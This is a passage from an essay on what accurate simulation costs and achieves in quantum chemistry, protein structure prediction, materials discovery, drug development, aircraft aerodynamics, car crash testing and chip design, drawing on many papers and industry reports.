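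Low validity does less harm in this kind of search than the table suggests. Suppose a simulator mistakes the bad form for the good one in a quarter of the genes, so that its validity for random genomes is 0.5. A long search would get three-quarters of the genes right and end with 7,500 good forms, 50 standard deviations above average. Picking the best of a billion random genomes with the same simulator would gain about 3 standard deviations.

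Real designs are rarely this simple, because the effect of one part usually depends on the others. A search that builds on its own results, as Sims's and Feldt's did, also moves steadily away from the designs used to check the simulator, so a validity of 0.5 at the start may be much lower later. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, training a model step by step reached a higher true score than picking the best of many answers, but it too made the results worse when it went on too long.

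## What accurate simulation costs in chemistry, materials and medicine

Physicists have known the equations that govern electrons and nuclei since the 1920s, but chemists still can't solve them exactly for anything much larger than a small molecule. Drexler acknowledged this gap in *Radical Abundance*, writing that nobody calculates the tensile strength of a particular grade of steel. A reader of *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* quotes the passage.

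### The price of an exact answer

Electrons repel one another, so where each one goes depends on all the others. An exact calculation has to include every way of distributing the electrons among the available orbitals, which are the states an electron can occupy. Shayit, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Quadrillion Determinant Barrier in Numerically Exact Configuration Interaction*, describe the largest such calculation up to that time. It covered a single magnesium atom. They gave its 12 electrons a choice of 100 orbitals, so the number of arrangements was

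100! / (12! × 88!) ≈ 1.05 × 10¹⁵

The calculation took 8.6 hours on 1,500 nodes of a supercomputer. It used 457 terabytes of memory, and would have needed about 112,000 terabytes without a new way of compressing the data. Two magnesium atoms treated the same way would have 24 electrons and 200 orbitals, which allow about 6 × 10³⁰ arrangements, making the problem about six million billion times larger than for one atom.

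Methods that need less computation leave out some detail. Coupled cluster methods start by assuming that each electron responds to the average effect of the others, then add corrections for electrons that move in pairs (the version known as CCSD) and, approximately, in threes (CCSD(T)). Density functional theory (DFT) tracks only the electrons' overall density and needs far less computation. *Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry?* (Gundlach, Sharkey and colleagues, 2025) compares how the required computation grows with *N*, the number of mathematical functions that describe the electrons. *N* rises with the size of the molecule.

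| Method | Cost grows as | Cost at twice the size | Cost at ten times the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFT | *N*³ | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| CCSD | *N*⁶ | 64 times | 1 million times |
| CCSD(T) | *N*⁷ | 128 times | 10 million times |
| Exact, starting from *N* = 20 | 4ᴺ | 1 trillion times | 10¹⁰⁸ times |

Chemists call CCSD(T), a coupled cluster method, the gold standard, and its results sometimes match laboratory measurements. But *Cracking the Quantum Scaling Limit with Machine Learned Electron Densities* (2022) describes coupled cluster calculations as virtually impossible for more than a few dozen atoms. Density functional theory (DFT) can handle a few hundred atoms, while a simulation of a protein in water may contain 80,000.

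Rough answers are often useless because binding strength depends exponentially on energy. At room temperature, an error of 0.06 electronvolts makes the predicted strength of a drug's binding wrong by a factor of ten, and an error of 0.12 makes it wrong by a factor of 100. The binding energy is a tiny difference between two huge totals, the energies before and after binding. A single magnesium atom has a total energy of about 5,400 electronvolts. Approximate methods work as well as they do because many of their errors are the same in both totals and cancel.

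DFT's errors come mostly from the functional, a formula that approximates how electrons affect one another's energy. No single functional suits every substance. *Matlantis-PFP v8* (Shinagawa, Takamoto and colleagues, 2026) reports that PBE, the standard functional for materials, gives crystal formation energies that differ from experiment by 0.05 to 0.2 electronvolts per atom.

An exact calculation can take far more computing than the problem requires, however. Researchers had calculated the exact energy of propane using a very simple set of orbitals, which still allowed 1.3 trillion arrangements of electrons. Loos, Damour and colleagues (2024), in *Go Green*, obtained almost exactly the same energy with far less computing by selecting the few arrangements that mattered. Feist's critics were right that a simulation doesn't have to include everything, but for most large molecules nobody can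 check the approximate result against an exact one.

Quantum computers may also help. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that quantum machines could become the cheaper option for exact calculations around 2032 and for CCSD(T) around 2036. They expect no such advantage over DFT before 2050, if ever. These dates assume that hardware improves steadily and that a good starting state is easy to prepare. Preparing one remains a major practical problem.

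### A trillion steps

Designers also need to know how molecules move. In molecular dynamics, a program calculates the force on every atom, moves each atom slightly and repeats. Light atoms vibrate so fast that each step can cover only about one femtosecond, or 10⁻¹⁵ seconds. Simulating one millisecond therefore takes about a trillion steps, and *Implicit Machine Learning Force Fields Accelerate Molecular Dynamics Simulations* (2026) notes that events such as protein folding take microseconds to milliseconds.

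Most programs save time by using a classical force field, which treats atoms roughly as charged balls on springs. *Characterizing Machine Learning Force Fields as Emerging Molecular Dynamics Workloads* (2026) cites a speed of 687 nanoseconds of simulated motion per day for a system of 82,000 atoms. At that rate, simulating a millisecond takes four years. For 204 million atoms, the speed falls to 35 nanoseconds per day, and a millisecond takes 78 years.

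More computers help only up to a point, because each time step starts from the result of the one before. Computers can share the work within a step or run many short simulations in parallel, but a thousand computers can't each simulate a thousandth of the same millisecond at once. Special-purpose machines such as Anton run simulations with classical force fields faster.

This is why chemists use docking to search hundreds of millions of molecules. A docking program usually keeps the protein rigid, tries the molecule in different positions and scores the fit with a simple formula. It can screen so many molecules because it ignores most of the motion and most of the quantum mechanics, which also makes its results less accurate.

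### Shortcuts that learn from calculations

A learned potential is a faster substitute for a quantum calculation. It is trained on the results of many such calculations and predicts the energy of a group of atoms, and the forces on them, from their positions. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) describes a training set of more than 140 million DFT calculations on systems of up to 350 atoms. These took billions of core-hours, and one billion core-hours is about 114,000 years on a single processor core. *Zatom-2* (2026) describes a similar dataset for materials, with about 118 million calculations.

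Drexler's case is strong here because researchers calculated these energies from known laws instead of measuring them in a laboratory, and anyone can now reuse the training data. Chemists can also start from more accurate calculations. *Accelerating CCSD(T) on Graphical Processing Units (GPUs)* (2025) describes using a limited number of CCSD(T) results to train force fields that need less computation and to develop better functionals.

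But a learned potential also reproduces the errors of the method it was trained on, as NeuralFoil reproduces XFoil's. Shinagawa and colleagues note that the best potentials now match PBE to within a few hundredths of an electronvolt per atom, which is less than PBE's own error, so matching it more closely may not improve predictions about real crystals. They therefore trained a potential on a more accurate functional that takes about four times as much computation to run. This halved the average error in predicted melting points compared with potentials trained on PBE. The remaining error was about 130 degrees Celsius, which is more than the 95-degree difference between the melting points of tin and lead.

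*Errors that matter* (2026) addresses this problem by combining potentials with several versions of DFT and using experimental data to calibrate estimates of how far their predictions are from reality.

Learned potentials are much faster than DFT but much slower than classical force fields. *Accelerating Molecular Dynamics Simulations with Foundation Neural Network Models* (2025) reports just over 7 nanoseconds a day for a protein with a small molecule attached, on one graphics processor. At that speed, simulating a millisecond would take about 390 years. In *FlashMD*, Bigi, Kristiadi and Chong (2025) trained a model to predict where atoms will be after 10 to 100 ordinary steps. If each longer step took no longer to compute than an ordinary one, the 390 years would fall to between 4 and 39.

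Older methods are sometimes still better than machine learning. *Are universal machine learning interatomic potentials (uMLIPs) a real alternative* (2026) compared learned potentials meant for all materials with the best classical formulas on four substances that form sheets a few atoms thick. Most of the learned potentials were less accurate, and they took 1,000 to 100,000 times as much computing. Four substances are a small sample, and these already had well-developed formulas, which a designer working on an unstudied substance wouldn't have.

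### AlphaFold and the record of evolution

Before AlphaFold, some programs predicted a protein's shape by searching for the one with the lowest energy, which is usually the shape a protein settles into. They tried many shapes, scored each with an approximate energy formula and kept the best. This rarely worked, according to Outeiral (2026) in *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, because the formulas were crude and, among the astronomical number of possible shapes, many wrong ones scored well. Copying the measured structure of a related protein worked far better, if one existed.

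AlphaFold instead relied on correlations between mutations. If two amino acids, the units of a protein, touch in the folded molecule, a mutation that changes one may make the protein lose its shape unless the other changes to fit. Such pairs therefore tend to change together across the related proteins of many species, and these correlations show which parts of the protein lie close to each other. Earlier statistical methods had trouble distinguishing pairs that touch each other from pairs that only touch the same third amino acid. AlphaFold used deep learning to extract much more information from the correlations.

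Outeiral puts the cost of training AlphaFold 2 at about $80,000 in 2026 prices. The data cost far more to produce. The training examples came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that held about 140,000 measured structures in 2018. Measuring a single structure often took years and millions of dollars. Even at $10,000 each, the structures would have cost $1.4 billion. AlphaFold 2 also used evolved protein sequences, which were free to use but had been physically tested by natural selection.

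In 2020 AlphaFold 2 came close to a perfect score, even on the hardest proteins, in CASP, a contest in which programs predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet released. Two laboratories realized from its predictions that they had misread their own data. A third used a prediction to solve a structure in an afternoon after failing for two years. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* has since grown to over 260 million predictions. In *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025) consider predicting the shapes of single proteins a largely solved problem, apart from local details, irregular regions and the effects of mutations.

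Predictions are worse for proteins that change shape or bind to something else. CASP's co-founder John Moult says in Randolph's *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that a "whole string of these problems" is not fully solved. Antibodies are especially hard. A person's immune system produces an antibody within weeks, so it has no long shared history with its target, and *Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes* finds AlphaFold 2 less accurate without the signal that such a history provides. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that more than 30% of the multi-chain targets in the 2024 contest were very difficult, and that each team got only about a quarter of those right.

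The most useful evidence for drug design comes from *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026), which compared predictions with 489 unpublished structures of small molecules attached to a viral protein. AlphaFold 3, which models proteins together with other molecules, placed about 70% of the small molecules correctly, meaning within 0.2 nanometers. A docking program placed 40% correctly, even though it started with a measured structure of the protein. AlphaFold 3 did about as well on molecules unlike those in its training data, so simple memorization doesn't explain its success.

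AlphaFold 3 did badly when the protein moved. It predicted the movement in four of the 19 cases where the protein's backbone twisted to accommodate the molecule, and in none of the 20 where a loop swung open. Kim and colleagues also used molecules that had scored well in docking against three other proteins and had then been tested for binding in the laboratory. AlphaFold 3's confidence score was worse than the docking scores at separating the molecules that bound from those that didn't. A rival program, Boltz-2, was better at predicting binding strength. Abriata and Dal Peraro had called such predictions "totally unreliable" a year earlier.

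Other tests suggest that these programs learn patterns more than physics. In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) changed up to 40% of the amino acids in 200 proteins, choosing changes likely to do the most damage. For single-chain proteins, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same overall fold on average. They did not measure the altered proteins' structures, so some predictions may have been right. But AlphaFold 3 also mostly missed the fold changes that laboratories had found in 15 proteins after mutations of this kind.

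Protein structure prediction has continued to improve. Tamarind Bio, which sells access to prediction programs, reports in its blog post *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* that three newer models beat AlphaFold 3, including on antibodies. In November 2026 a Chinese team took several first places at the latest CASP. According to Mao and Yang (2026), in Xinhua's *Chinese research team wins several firsts in international protein structure prediction contest*, the team added more evolutionary data, ran several prediction programs in parallel and chose the best predictions.

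This evidence fits the view that the answer varies by field, and even from one kind of protein to another. Outeiral doubts that more measured structures alone would fix AlphaFold's weaknesses, which he attributes to its reliance on evolutionary correlations. A wholly new kind of molecule has no such correlations.

### A fluorescent protein 500 million years away

Programs trained on the same record can also design proteins. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes ESM3, which learned from 2.78 billion natural proteins. The researchers asked it for a new green fluorescent protein, of the kind that glows in some jellyfish and corals, and specified the few amino acids and the local structure that produce the glow.

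ESM3 generated many candidates, and the researchers used computer scores to choose 88 for a first laboratory test. One of these was very different from known fluorescent proteins but about 50 times dimmer than natural ones. The researchers then had ESM3 improve on it and tested a second batch of designs. The best, esmGFP, was about as bright as natural fluorescent proteins. In total, they tested fewer than 200 proteins in the laboratory.

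EsmGFP differs from the closest known fluorescent protein at 96 of its 229 amino acids. Natural fluorescent proteins that differ this much have typically been evolving apart for over 500 million years, which is where the figure in the paper's title comes from. ESM3 did not simulate those years. It had already learned from natural fluorescent proteins, and, unlike evolution, it did not have to keep an animal alive at every step. Still, blind mutation would have had almost no chance of finding a working protein with 96 changes in so few trials. The first design was faint, and the search gained a lot from one more round of laboratory work.

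### Predicted crystals and a robot laboratory

Crystals have no evolutionary record to learn from, so materials scientists have to rely more on calculation. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that proposes crystals, often by swapping elements in known ones. A neural network estimates each candidate's energy, density functional theory calculations check the promising ones, and the results become new training data. GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable relative to the materials in earlier databases, meaning that no mixture of those materials had a lower calculated energy. About 380,000 remained stable when the new structures were also compared with one another. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures.

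Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), two materials chemists, examined the GNoME list in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful all at once. Many were minor variations on known compounds, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements that would rule out most uses. Google DeepMind stood by its claims and pointed to the hundreds of predicted materials that others had made. Researchers made most of those materials without GNoME's help. The materials show that the predictions are sometimes right, but not how many of the remaining compounds a chemist could make.

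The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tried to close the gap between predicting materials and making them, using robots that mix powders, heat them and examine the products with X-rays. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. The team took the targets from DFT calculations in the Materials Project, a public database, and compared them with GNoME's data.

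In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the A-Lab's X-ray data and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. Their main objection was that the DFT calculations gave every atom a fixed place, while in many real crystals two elements share the same sites at random. A calculation can therefore predict a new, ordered compound where a furnace produces a disordered one that chemists already know. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, replied that it was meant to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that a person could analyze the X-ray patterns more carefully.

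The critics make the stronger case about novelty. The A-Lab did show that robots can run such experiments around the clock, but speed is less useful if the software can't identify the materials they make.

### Medicines

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) reports that, by the end of 2023, 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had succeeded in phase 1, which mainly tests safety, and four of ten had succeeded in phase 2, which tests for signs that a drug works. These counts include only drugs that had completed the phase. *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors* (Biotechnology Innovation Organization, 2021) gives average success rates for all drugs of 52% in phase 1, 29% in phase 2, 58% in phase 3 and 91% at approval.

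If AI-discovered drugs had the usual success rates from phase 3 onwards, their overall chance of approval would be about 18%, compared with 8% for all drugs. Most of that gain comes from phase 1. The phase 2 sample is too small to show an improvement, since four successes out of ten are consistent with a true rate from about 12% to 74%. A computer can check a molecule for known causes of toxicity more easily than it can predict whether blocking a particular protein will help a patient, which may explain why most of the gain is in phase 1. Some companies also chose proteins that other drugs had already shown to be good targets.

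Later trials have had mixed results. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, tested rentosertib, a drug from Insilico Medicine, on 71 people with a disease that scars the lungs. After 12 weeks, the 18 patients on the highest once-daily dose could on average breathe out 98 milliliters more than before, while the 17 on a placebo could breathe out 20 milliliters less. This is encouraging, but the groups were small and the trial was short. In May 2025, another company, Recursion, dropped REC-994, its drug for a disease of blood vessels in the brain, after longer treatment failed to confirm early signs of benefit.

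The drug that has come furthest, a psoriasis pill called zasocitinib, relied heavily on physics simulation. It came from a collaboration between Nimbus Therapeutics and Schrödinger, whose software uses molecular dynamics to estimate how small changes to a molecule affect its binding. Takeda, which bought the drug, announced in December 2025 that it had succeeded in two phase 3 trials. Whether zasocitinib counts as AI-discovered depends on the definition, but it is good evidence that simulation can help produce an effective medicine.

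Regulators accept computational evidence for some purposes. A 2022 U.S. law ended the federal requirement for animal tests before human trials and named computer models among the alternatives. In April 2025 the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a plan to phase out many animal tests, starting with those for antibody drugs. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency asks companies to show that an AI model is credible for the specific question it is used to answer, with stronger evidence where a mistake could do more harm. The guidance does not cover drug discovery, so companies may use any method to find candidates.

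European regulators have moved towards the computed comparison groups that Amodei hopes for. In 2022 the European Medicines Agency endorsed a method that predicts how each patient would do without the drug and uses the predictions to reduce the number of patients a trial needs, though the trial still has a real control group. In January 2026 the agency and the FDA published shared principles for using AI in drug development. Neither step lets a company use a simulation instead of a trial to show that a drug works.

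The time savings so far have come mostly before clinical trials. By Insilico's own account, its projects typically take 12 to 18 months to produce a candidate ready for formal safety studies, compared with two and a half to four years by older methods, and its chemists make only 60 to 200 molecules per project. Its drug rentosertib reached that stage in early 2021, after about 18 months. The results of a 12-week trial appeared more than four years later, in June 2025, and the drug still needed larger and longer trials.

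## What simulation has changed in the design of aircraft, cars and chips

The aircraft, car and chip industries have used simulation for about half a century and now run most of their trials on computers, but their projects as a whole have not sped up to match. New airliners take longer to reach passengers than they did in 1980.

### Wings at Boeing

Engineers use computational fluid dynamics (CFD) to calculate how air or another fluid flows around an object. In *Thirty Years of Development and Application of CFD at Boeing Commercial Airplanes, Seattle* (2005), three Boeing engineers, Johnson, Tinoco and Yu, estimated that the company made 100 to 200 CFD runs in 1973 and more than 20,000 in 2002.

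Meanwhile, Boeing tested fewer wings in wind tunnels. A Boeing chart in Ball's *Contributions of CFD to the 787* (2008) gives 77 wings for the 767, an airliner of the early 1980s, and 11 for the 787, which was then in development. The counts in between are 38, 18 and 11.

How far the number of wings tested fell depends on what counts as a separate wing. When the 787 was still called the 7E7, the head of the program said in a Boeing press release that the company had tested "more than 50" wing configurations for the 767 and would probably test no more than a dozen for the new aircraft. Another Boeing release puts the earlier figure at up to 60. The number therefore fell by a factor of between four and seven.

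This is an example of the shortlist method. A wind-tunnel model takes nearly four months to make, with tolerances often within 0.15 millimeters, and even a slight change in a wing's twist requires a new wing. But CFD may not deserve all the credit, because each team also learned from earlier aircraft, and Johnson and colleagues wrote that the number of wings tested in recent programs depended more on how often the requirements changed.

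Boeing's engineers adopted computational fluid dynamics (CFD) more to reduce drag than to save time, and much of the benefit was better wings. Tinoco (2009), in *Validation and Minimizing CFD Uncertainty for Commercial Aircraft Applications*, attributes its use to "desperation". In the 1980s the engineers couldn't reach their drag targets by trial and error, so they began to specify the air pressure they wanted over the wing and have a program work out the shape. When that method fell short on a four-engine design in the 1990s, they had the program minimize drag directly.

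Johnson and colleagues also wrote that CFD had not yet had much effect on the rest of an aircraft's development. This matters because designing a large airliner's shape for cruise takes less than 20% of the aerodynamic work, according to Malik and Bushnell's *Role of Computational Fluid Dynamics and Wind Tunnels in Aeronautics R&D* (2012). Most of the rest goes into finding out how the aircraft behaves with its flaps out, ice on its wings or a failed engine, and in violent maneuvers. Engineers need this data to make the structure strong enough, write the flight-control software and program the simulators that train pilots.

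Wind tunnels supply most of these numbers, between 500,000 and a million measurements for a typical aircraft. Boeing expected to spend more than 15,000 hours in wind tunnels on the 787, even with so few wings to test. For this kind of work, a tunnel can be faster than a computer. Spalart and Venkatakrishnan (2016), in *On the role and challenges of CFD in the aerospace industry*, note that CFD costs less to start because it needs no physical model, but the tunnel becomes cheaper when engineers need hundreds of conditions. In 2009 Boeing ran thousands of cases a year on one of its more detailed flow programs, and at 3,000 a year, a million cases would take more than 300 years.

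### Why cruise is the easy case

An airliner at cruise is unusually easy to simulate. The air follows the surface of the wing closely, and friction matters only in a thin layer next to the skin and in the wake. Outside these regions and any shock waves, the air hardly swirls, so a program can use much simpler equations there. Boeing's main program for designing wings, TRANAIR, works this way.

When a wing meets the air at too steep an angle, the flow separates, meaning it stops following the surface and breaks up into eddies. Separation also occurs around flaps and during hard turns. Most programs calculate only the average flow and estimate the effect of eddies with a formula called a turbulence model. Its constants are fitted to experiments on simple flows, and it becomes unreliable when separation is extensive. Spalart and Venkatakrishnan show results from a workshop at which many teams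 simulated the same wing with its flaps out. Even the better group of programs overestimated the wing's maximum lift and the angle at which it occurs. A designer who trusted them would underestimate the speed at which the aircraft stalls.

Tinoco describes a test that was fairer than most because the predictions were made before the wind-tunnel measurements. Teams at a 2006 workshop calculated how much an aircraft's drag would change if a small fairing were added where the wing meets the body. Their answers disagreed, although all the programs were considered validated. Some teams had predicted a large region of separated flow at the joint, with odd pressures on the wing. After Tinoco removed those results, the rest agreed fairly well, and NASA's wind-tunnel test in October 2007 confirmed them. This is encouraging, but it depended on an expert's judgment about which results to discard.

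Wind tunnels have a gap of their own, because their models are small. What matters is the Reynolds number,

*Re* = density × speed × length / viscosity

which compares the air's momentum with its stickiness. Tinoco's examples use 3 million for an ordinary tunnel and 40 million for flight. Boeing uses CFD to correct for the difference, so each method makes up for some of the other's errors. Sometimes the fault is hard to place. Tinoco recalls a team that spent nearly a year trying to match measurements at a condition where the slightest change in speed or angle moved the shock wave on the wing.

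A program could avoid turbulence models by calculating every eddy, but the cost rises very steeply. In the standard estimate, the smallest eddies are smaller than the largest by a factor of about *Re*⁰·⁷⁵. At a Reynolds number of 40 million that factor is about 500,000, so if the largest eddies are as big as a seven-meter-wide wing, the smallest measure about a hundredth of a millimeter. The grid must be that fine in all three dimensions, which makes the number of points grow as *Re*²·²⁵. The time steps must shrink too, and their number grows as *Re*⁰·⁷⁵. The total cost therefore grows as

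*Re*²·²⁵ × *Re*⁰·⁷⁵ = *Re*³

Doubling the Reynolds number takes eight times as much computing, and raising it from 3 million to 40 million takes about 2,400 times as much. In 2000 Spalart estimated that a complete calculation for an airliner would need 10¹⁶ grid points and about 50 million time steps, and guessed that computers would be able to do it around 2080. If each point took 1,000 operations per step, the calculation would take 16 years on a machine performing 10¹⁸ operations a second.

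A compromise is to calculate the large eddies in the airflow and model the small ones. At a 2022 workshop on aircraft with their flaps out, programs that did this generally predicted maximum lift better than those that averaged all the eddies. They still take far more computing, which makes them hard to use for a million conditions.

Learned surrogates can reduce that computation. NeuralFoil does so for wing cross-sections, and by 2026 other networks could predict the airflow over a whole car in seconds, so engineers can quickly see the effect of changing the bodywork. Researchers trained these networks on public collections of simulated cars, such as *DrivAerML* (2024), which contains 500 variants of one car shape. But surrogates reproduce the errors of the simulators they learn from, and nobody has a large collection of trustworthy results for airliners close to stalling. Surrogates have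 therefore done much more to increase the number of designs engineers can test than to make the results reliable, and the hard problems in aerodynamics mainly require more reliable results.

### From launch to first passenger

If faster wing design had made whole aircraft faster to develop, the dates should show it. They show the opposite:

| Aircraft | Launch | Years to first flight | Years from first flight to service | Total years |
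|---|---|---|---|---|
| 767 | July 1978 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| 777 | October 1990 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| 787 | April 2004 | 5.6 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| 777X | November 2013 | 6.2 | about 7 or more | 13 or more |

The 777X is a larger version of the 777 with new wings and engines. In November 2026, Emirates president Tim Clark said he expected the airline to receive its first 777Xs towards the end of 2027, although two weeks earlier he had hoped for May or June, according to *Emirates erwartet erste 777X erst Ende 2027 und entscheidet bald über 787*, an article on the German site airliners.de.

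Most of these delays had little to do with the shape of the wing, so they don't mean that simulation failed. Boeing had suppliers around the world build large sections of the 787, and many arrived unfinished. It also ran short of fasteners. But one delay did come from a bad prediction. In 2009, a test on a full-sized airframe showed that the joint between wing and body needed reinforcing, which the stress calculations had missed.

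The 777X has spent more than half of its long development in flight testing and certification. Regulators became stricter after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. *Boeing meldet neue Verzögerungen bei der 777X* reports that Boeing's chief executive blamed a recent delay on approval of the engine, and Insider Monkey's *GE Aerospace (GE) Ships Redesigned Engines to Boeing (BA)* (2026) describes a durability problem with one of the engine's seals. Even a modest change to an existing design can take years to approve. The 737-7, a shorter version of the MAX, first flew in 2018, and Boeing (2026) announced its certification in the third quarter of 2026.

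Production adds delay after approval. Reuters' *Boeing jetliner production challenges weigh on third-quarter results* (2026) reports that supply problems and slow airliner production contributed to a larger loss than investors expected.

Boeing launched the 787 in 2004 and planned to have it in service in 2008. Even without the delays, it would have taken about as long as the 767, with a seventh as many wings tested in the wind tunnel. But the 787 was a more ambitious aircraft, with a body made largely of carbon fiber, and Boeing expected it to use 20% less fuel per passenger than similar aircraft. Nobody knows how long such an aircraft would have taken without CFD, but the plan suggests that Boeing used its better tools to design a better aircraft in about the same time.

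Regulators could shorten the last stage by accepting calculations in place of some flight tests. In 2008 Ball called the practice of the time "certification by demonstration" and asked when certification by simulation would arrive. Spalart and Venkatakrishnan describe early efforts to use simulation to certify small changes to existing aircraft. They say regulators hesitate because engineers have decades of experience predicting flight from wind-tunnel results, and the tunnels have hardly changed, whereas CFD programs change every year. A mistake could also mean redesigning the wing of an aircraft already in production.

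### Crashing cars on a computer

Car safety engineers have gone further in replacing prototypes with simulation. According to ESI Group, which sells crash-simulation software, German carmakers became interested in the method in 1978, after a talk in Stuttgart about simulating a fighter plane hitting a nuclear power plant. All seven German carmakers later joined in testing two commercial programs.

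Crash simulation programs use finite element analysis. At each time step, the computer works out the forces between neighboring pieces of the car and moves each piece accordingly. A step must be shorter than the time a sound wave takes to cross the smallest piece, or the calculation becomes unstable. Sound travels through steel at about 5,000 meters a second, so a five-millimeter piece allows steps of about one microsecond. A crash lasts about a tenth of a second, so it takes about 100,000 steps, compared with the trillion needed to follow a protein for a millisecond. A crash is one of the better subjects for simulation because it needs relatively few steps, the laws of motion are well known, and laboratories can measure how a sheet of steel bends and tears.

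*The impact of crash simulation on productivity and problem-solving in automotive R&D* (Spethmann, Thomke and Herstatt, 2006) traces how crash simulation developed over 35 years. It draws on interviews with 29 experts from all the major German manufacturers and from American universities, and divides the history into five phases, each of which brought a large change in either productivity or the ability to solve problems. The study relies on experts' accounts, so it can't show how much time simulation saved, but it usefully distinguishes two benefits of a better simulator. A manufacturer can do the same work with fewer people and prototypes, or solve problems it couldn't solve before.

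Thomke gave an example of the second kind in *Enlightened Experimentation* (2001). A BMW team wanted to make a car safer in side impacts. In earlier crash tests, part of the post between the front and rear doors had folded near the bottom. The engineers found through simulation that reinforcing that part, the obvious remedy, made the car do worse, and that they should weaken it instead. They ran 91 simulated crashes and two real ones, and improved the car's side-impact performance by about 30%. If every idea had required a prototype, they might never have tested weakening the post, because it seemed foolish.

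BMW later dropped early crash prototypes for some cars. SIMULIA's *Predictive Crashworthiness Simulation in a Virtual Design Process without Hardware Testing* explains that BMW's engineers now get their first physical test results only after the company has made the tools for mass production. The validity of their models therefore matters more, because a design change at that point is extremely expensive and the engineers no longer have early crash results to correct the models with.

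The first BMW developed this way was the 6 Series Gran Coupé, according to Dassault Systèmes' *Moving Towards Zero-Prototyping for Automotive Passive Safety*. Crash tests of the first cars off the production line closely matched the predictions. Accurate prediction required details that earlier models had left out, such as the tearing of metal and the failure of spot welds. Without these, the simulated firewall between engine and passengers was 30% too stiff, so the program underestimated how much of the front of the car would be pushed into the cabin. Dassault Systèmes sells the software and so has an interest in reporting success, but it also calls real crash tests the final proof.

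German regulators have since accepted simulation for part of that proof. BMW Group's *Hybrid homologation of the future* (2026) reports that the national motor authority now treats BMW's simulations as equivalent to certain physical crash tests. Outside inspectors first had to audit the method, which BMW had been developing since 2024 and which drew on some 20 years of comparing simulated crashes with real ones. The approval shows that a regulator will give up a physical test when a company can document a simulator's record in detail. Aircraft makers would find it harder to build such a record because they crash or break very few of their products.

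BMW ran about 90,000 crash simulations for its latest 7 Series, and a complex one can take 30 hours on about 300 processors. Garcke, in *Data Science and Management in Virtual Product Development*, writes that each manufacturer typically runs more than 10,000 simulations a week. Physical testing has not fallen in proportion as simulation has grown, partly because engineers now check many more kinds of accident. In an interview published by Keysight, Volkswagen's head of vehicle safety said the company could handle more complex scenarios "with the same amount of testing", though it hoped to do without prototypes in future.

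Machine learning may make some of these simulations unnecessary. WardsAuto's *BMW Using AI to Plan Crash Test Performance on Drawing Board* reports that BMW's engineers trained models on past crashes and accurately predicted the force on a dummy's shin in a range of crash types. BMW has also begun working with the French company Mistral AI on a model trained on BMW's simulation records, which exceed a petabyte (BMW Group, 2026). BMW presents this as a way to analyze results faster, and hasn't yet reported any effect on how long a car takes to develop.

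### Why chips usually do what the computer predicts

Chip designers depend on simulation even more, because they can't try out a design quickly or cheaply. A factory needs a set of masks, the patterned plates that define each layer of the chip. For an advanced process the masks cost millions of dollars, the first chips take months to make, and a finished chip can't be rewired. In the 1960s engineers tested a circuit by wiring it together from separate components, but this became a poor guide to how the chip would behave once its components were microscopic and packed closely together.

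In the early 1970s Laurence Nagel and his colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote SPICE, a circuit simulator whose descendants are still in use. It relies on the rule that the total current flowing into any junction of a circuit must equal the total flowing out. For each component, the program has a formula that gives the current at any voltage. It finds the voltages that satisfy the rule at every junction, then advances a tiny step in time and solves the circuit again.

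For a simple transistor that is fully switched on, the formula is approximately

*I* = ½ × *k* × (*W*/*L*) × (*V* − *V*ₜ)²

*I* is the current, *W* and *L* are the width and length of the channel it flows through, and *V* is the controlling voltage. *V*ₜ is the voltage at which the transistor turns on, and *k* depends on the materials. The factory measures *k* and *V*ₜ on test transistors. Formulas for modern transistors have hundreds of such fitted numbers, which the factory supplies to its customers. The circuit designer mostly chooses sizes and connections.

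Transistors are predictable because a factory makes billions of nearly identical ones under tightly controlled conditions, and its rules forbid shapes it hasn't tested. Chip designers in effect stay inside a small region of the design space that other people have already measured thoroughly. Drug designers have no similar region to work in, because each new molecule is a new component.

Digital circuits also stop small errors from adding up. Suppose a circuit runs on one volt and reads anything below 0.3 volts as a 0 and anything above 0.7 as a 1. A gate that receives 0.8 volts will still put out almost exactly 0 or 1 volts, so the next gate gets a clean signal. Without such correction, a machine that needs all 100 of its parts to work will almost certainly fail if each part has a 5% chance of failing. Designers add further margins by simulating the circuit at high and low temperatures and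 voltages, and with transistors that are slower or faster than average. Drexler recommended much the same combination of well-understood parts, margins and modules.

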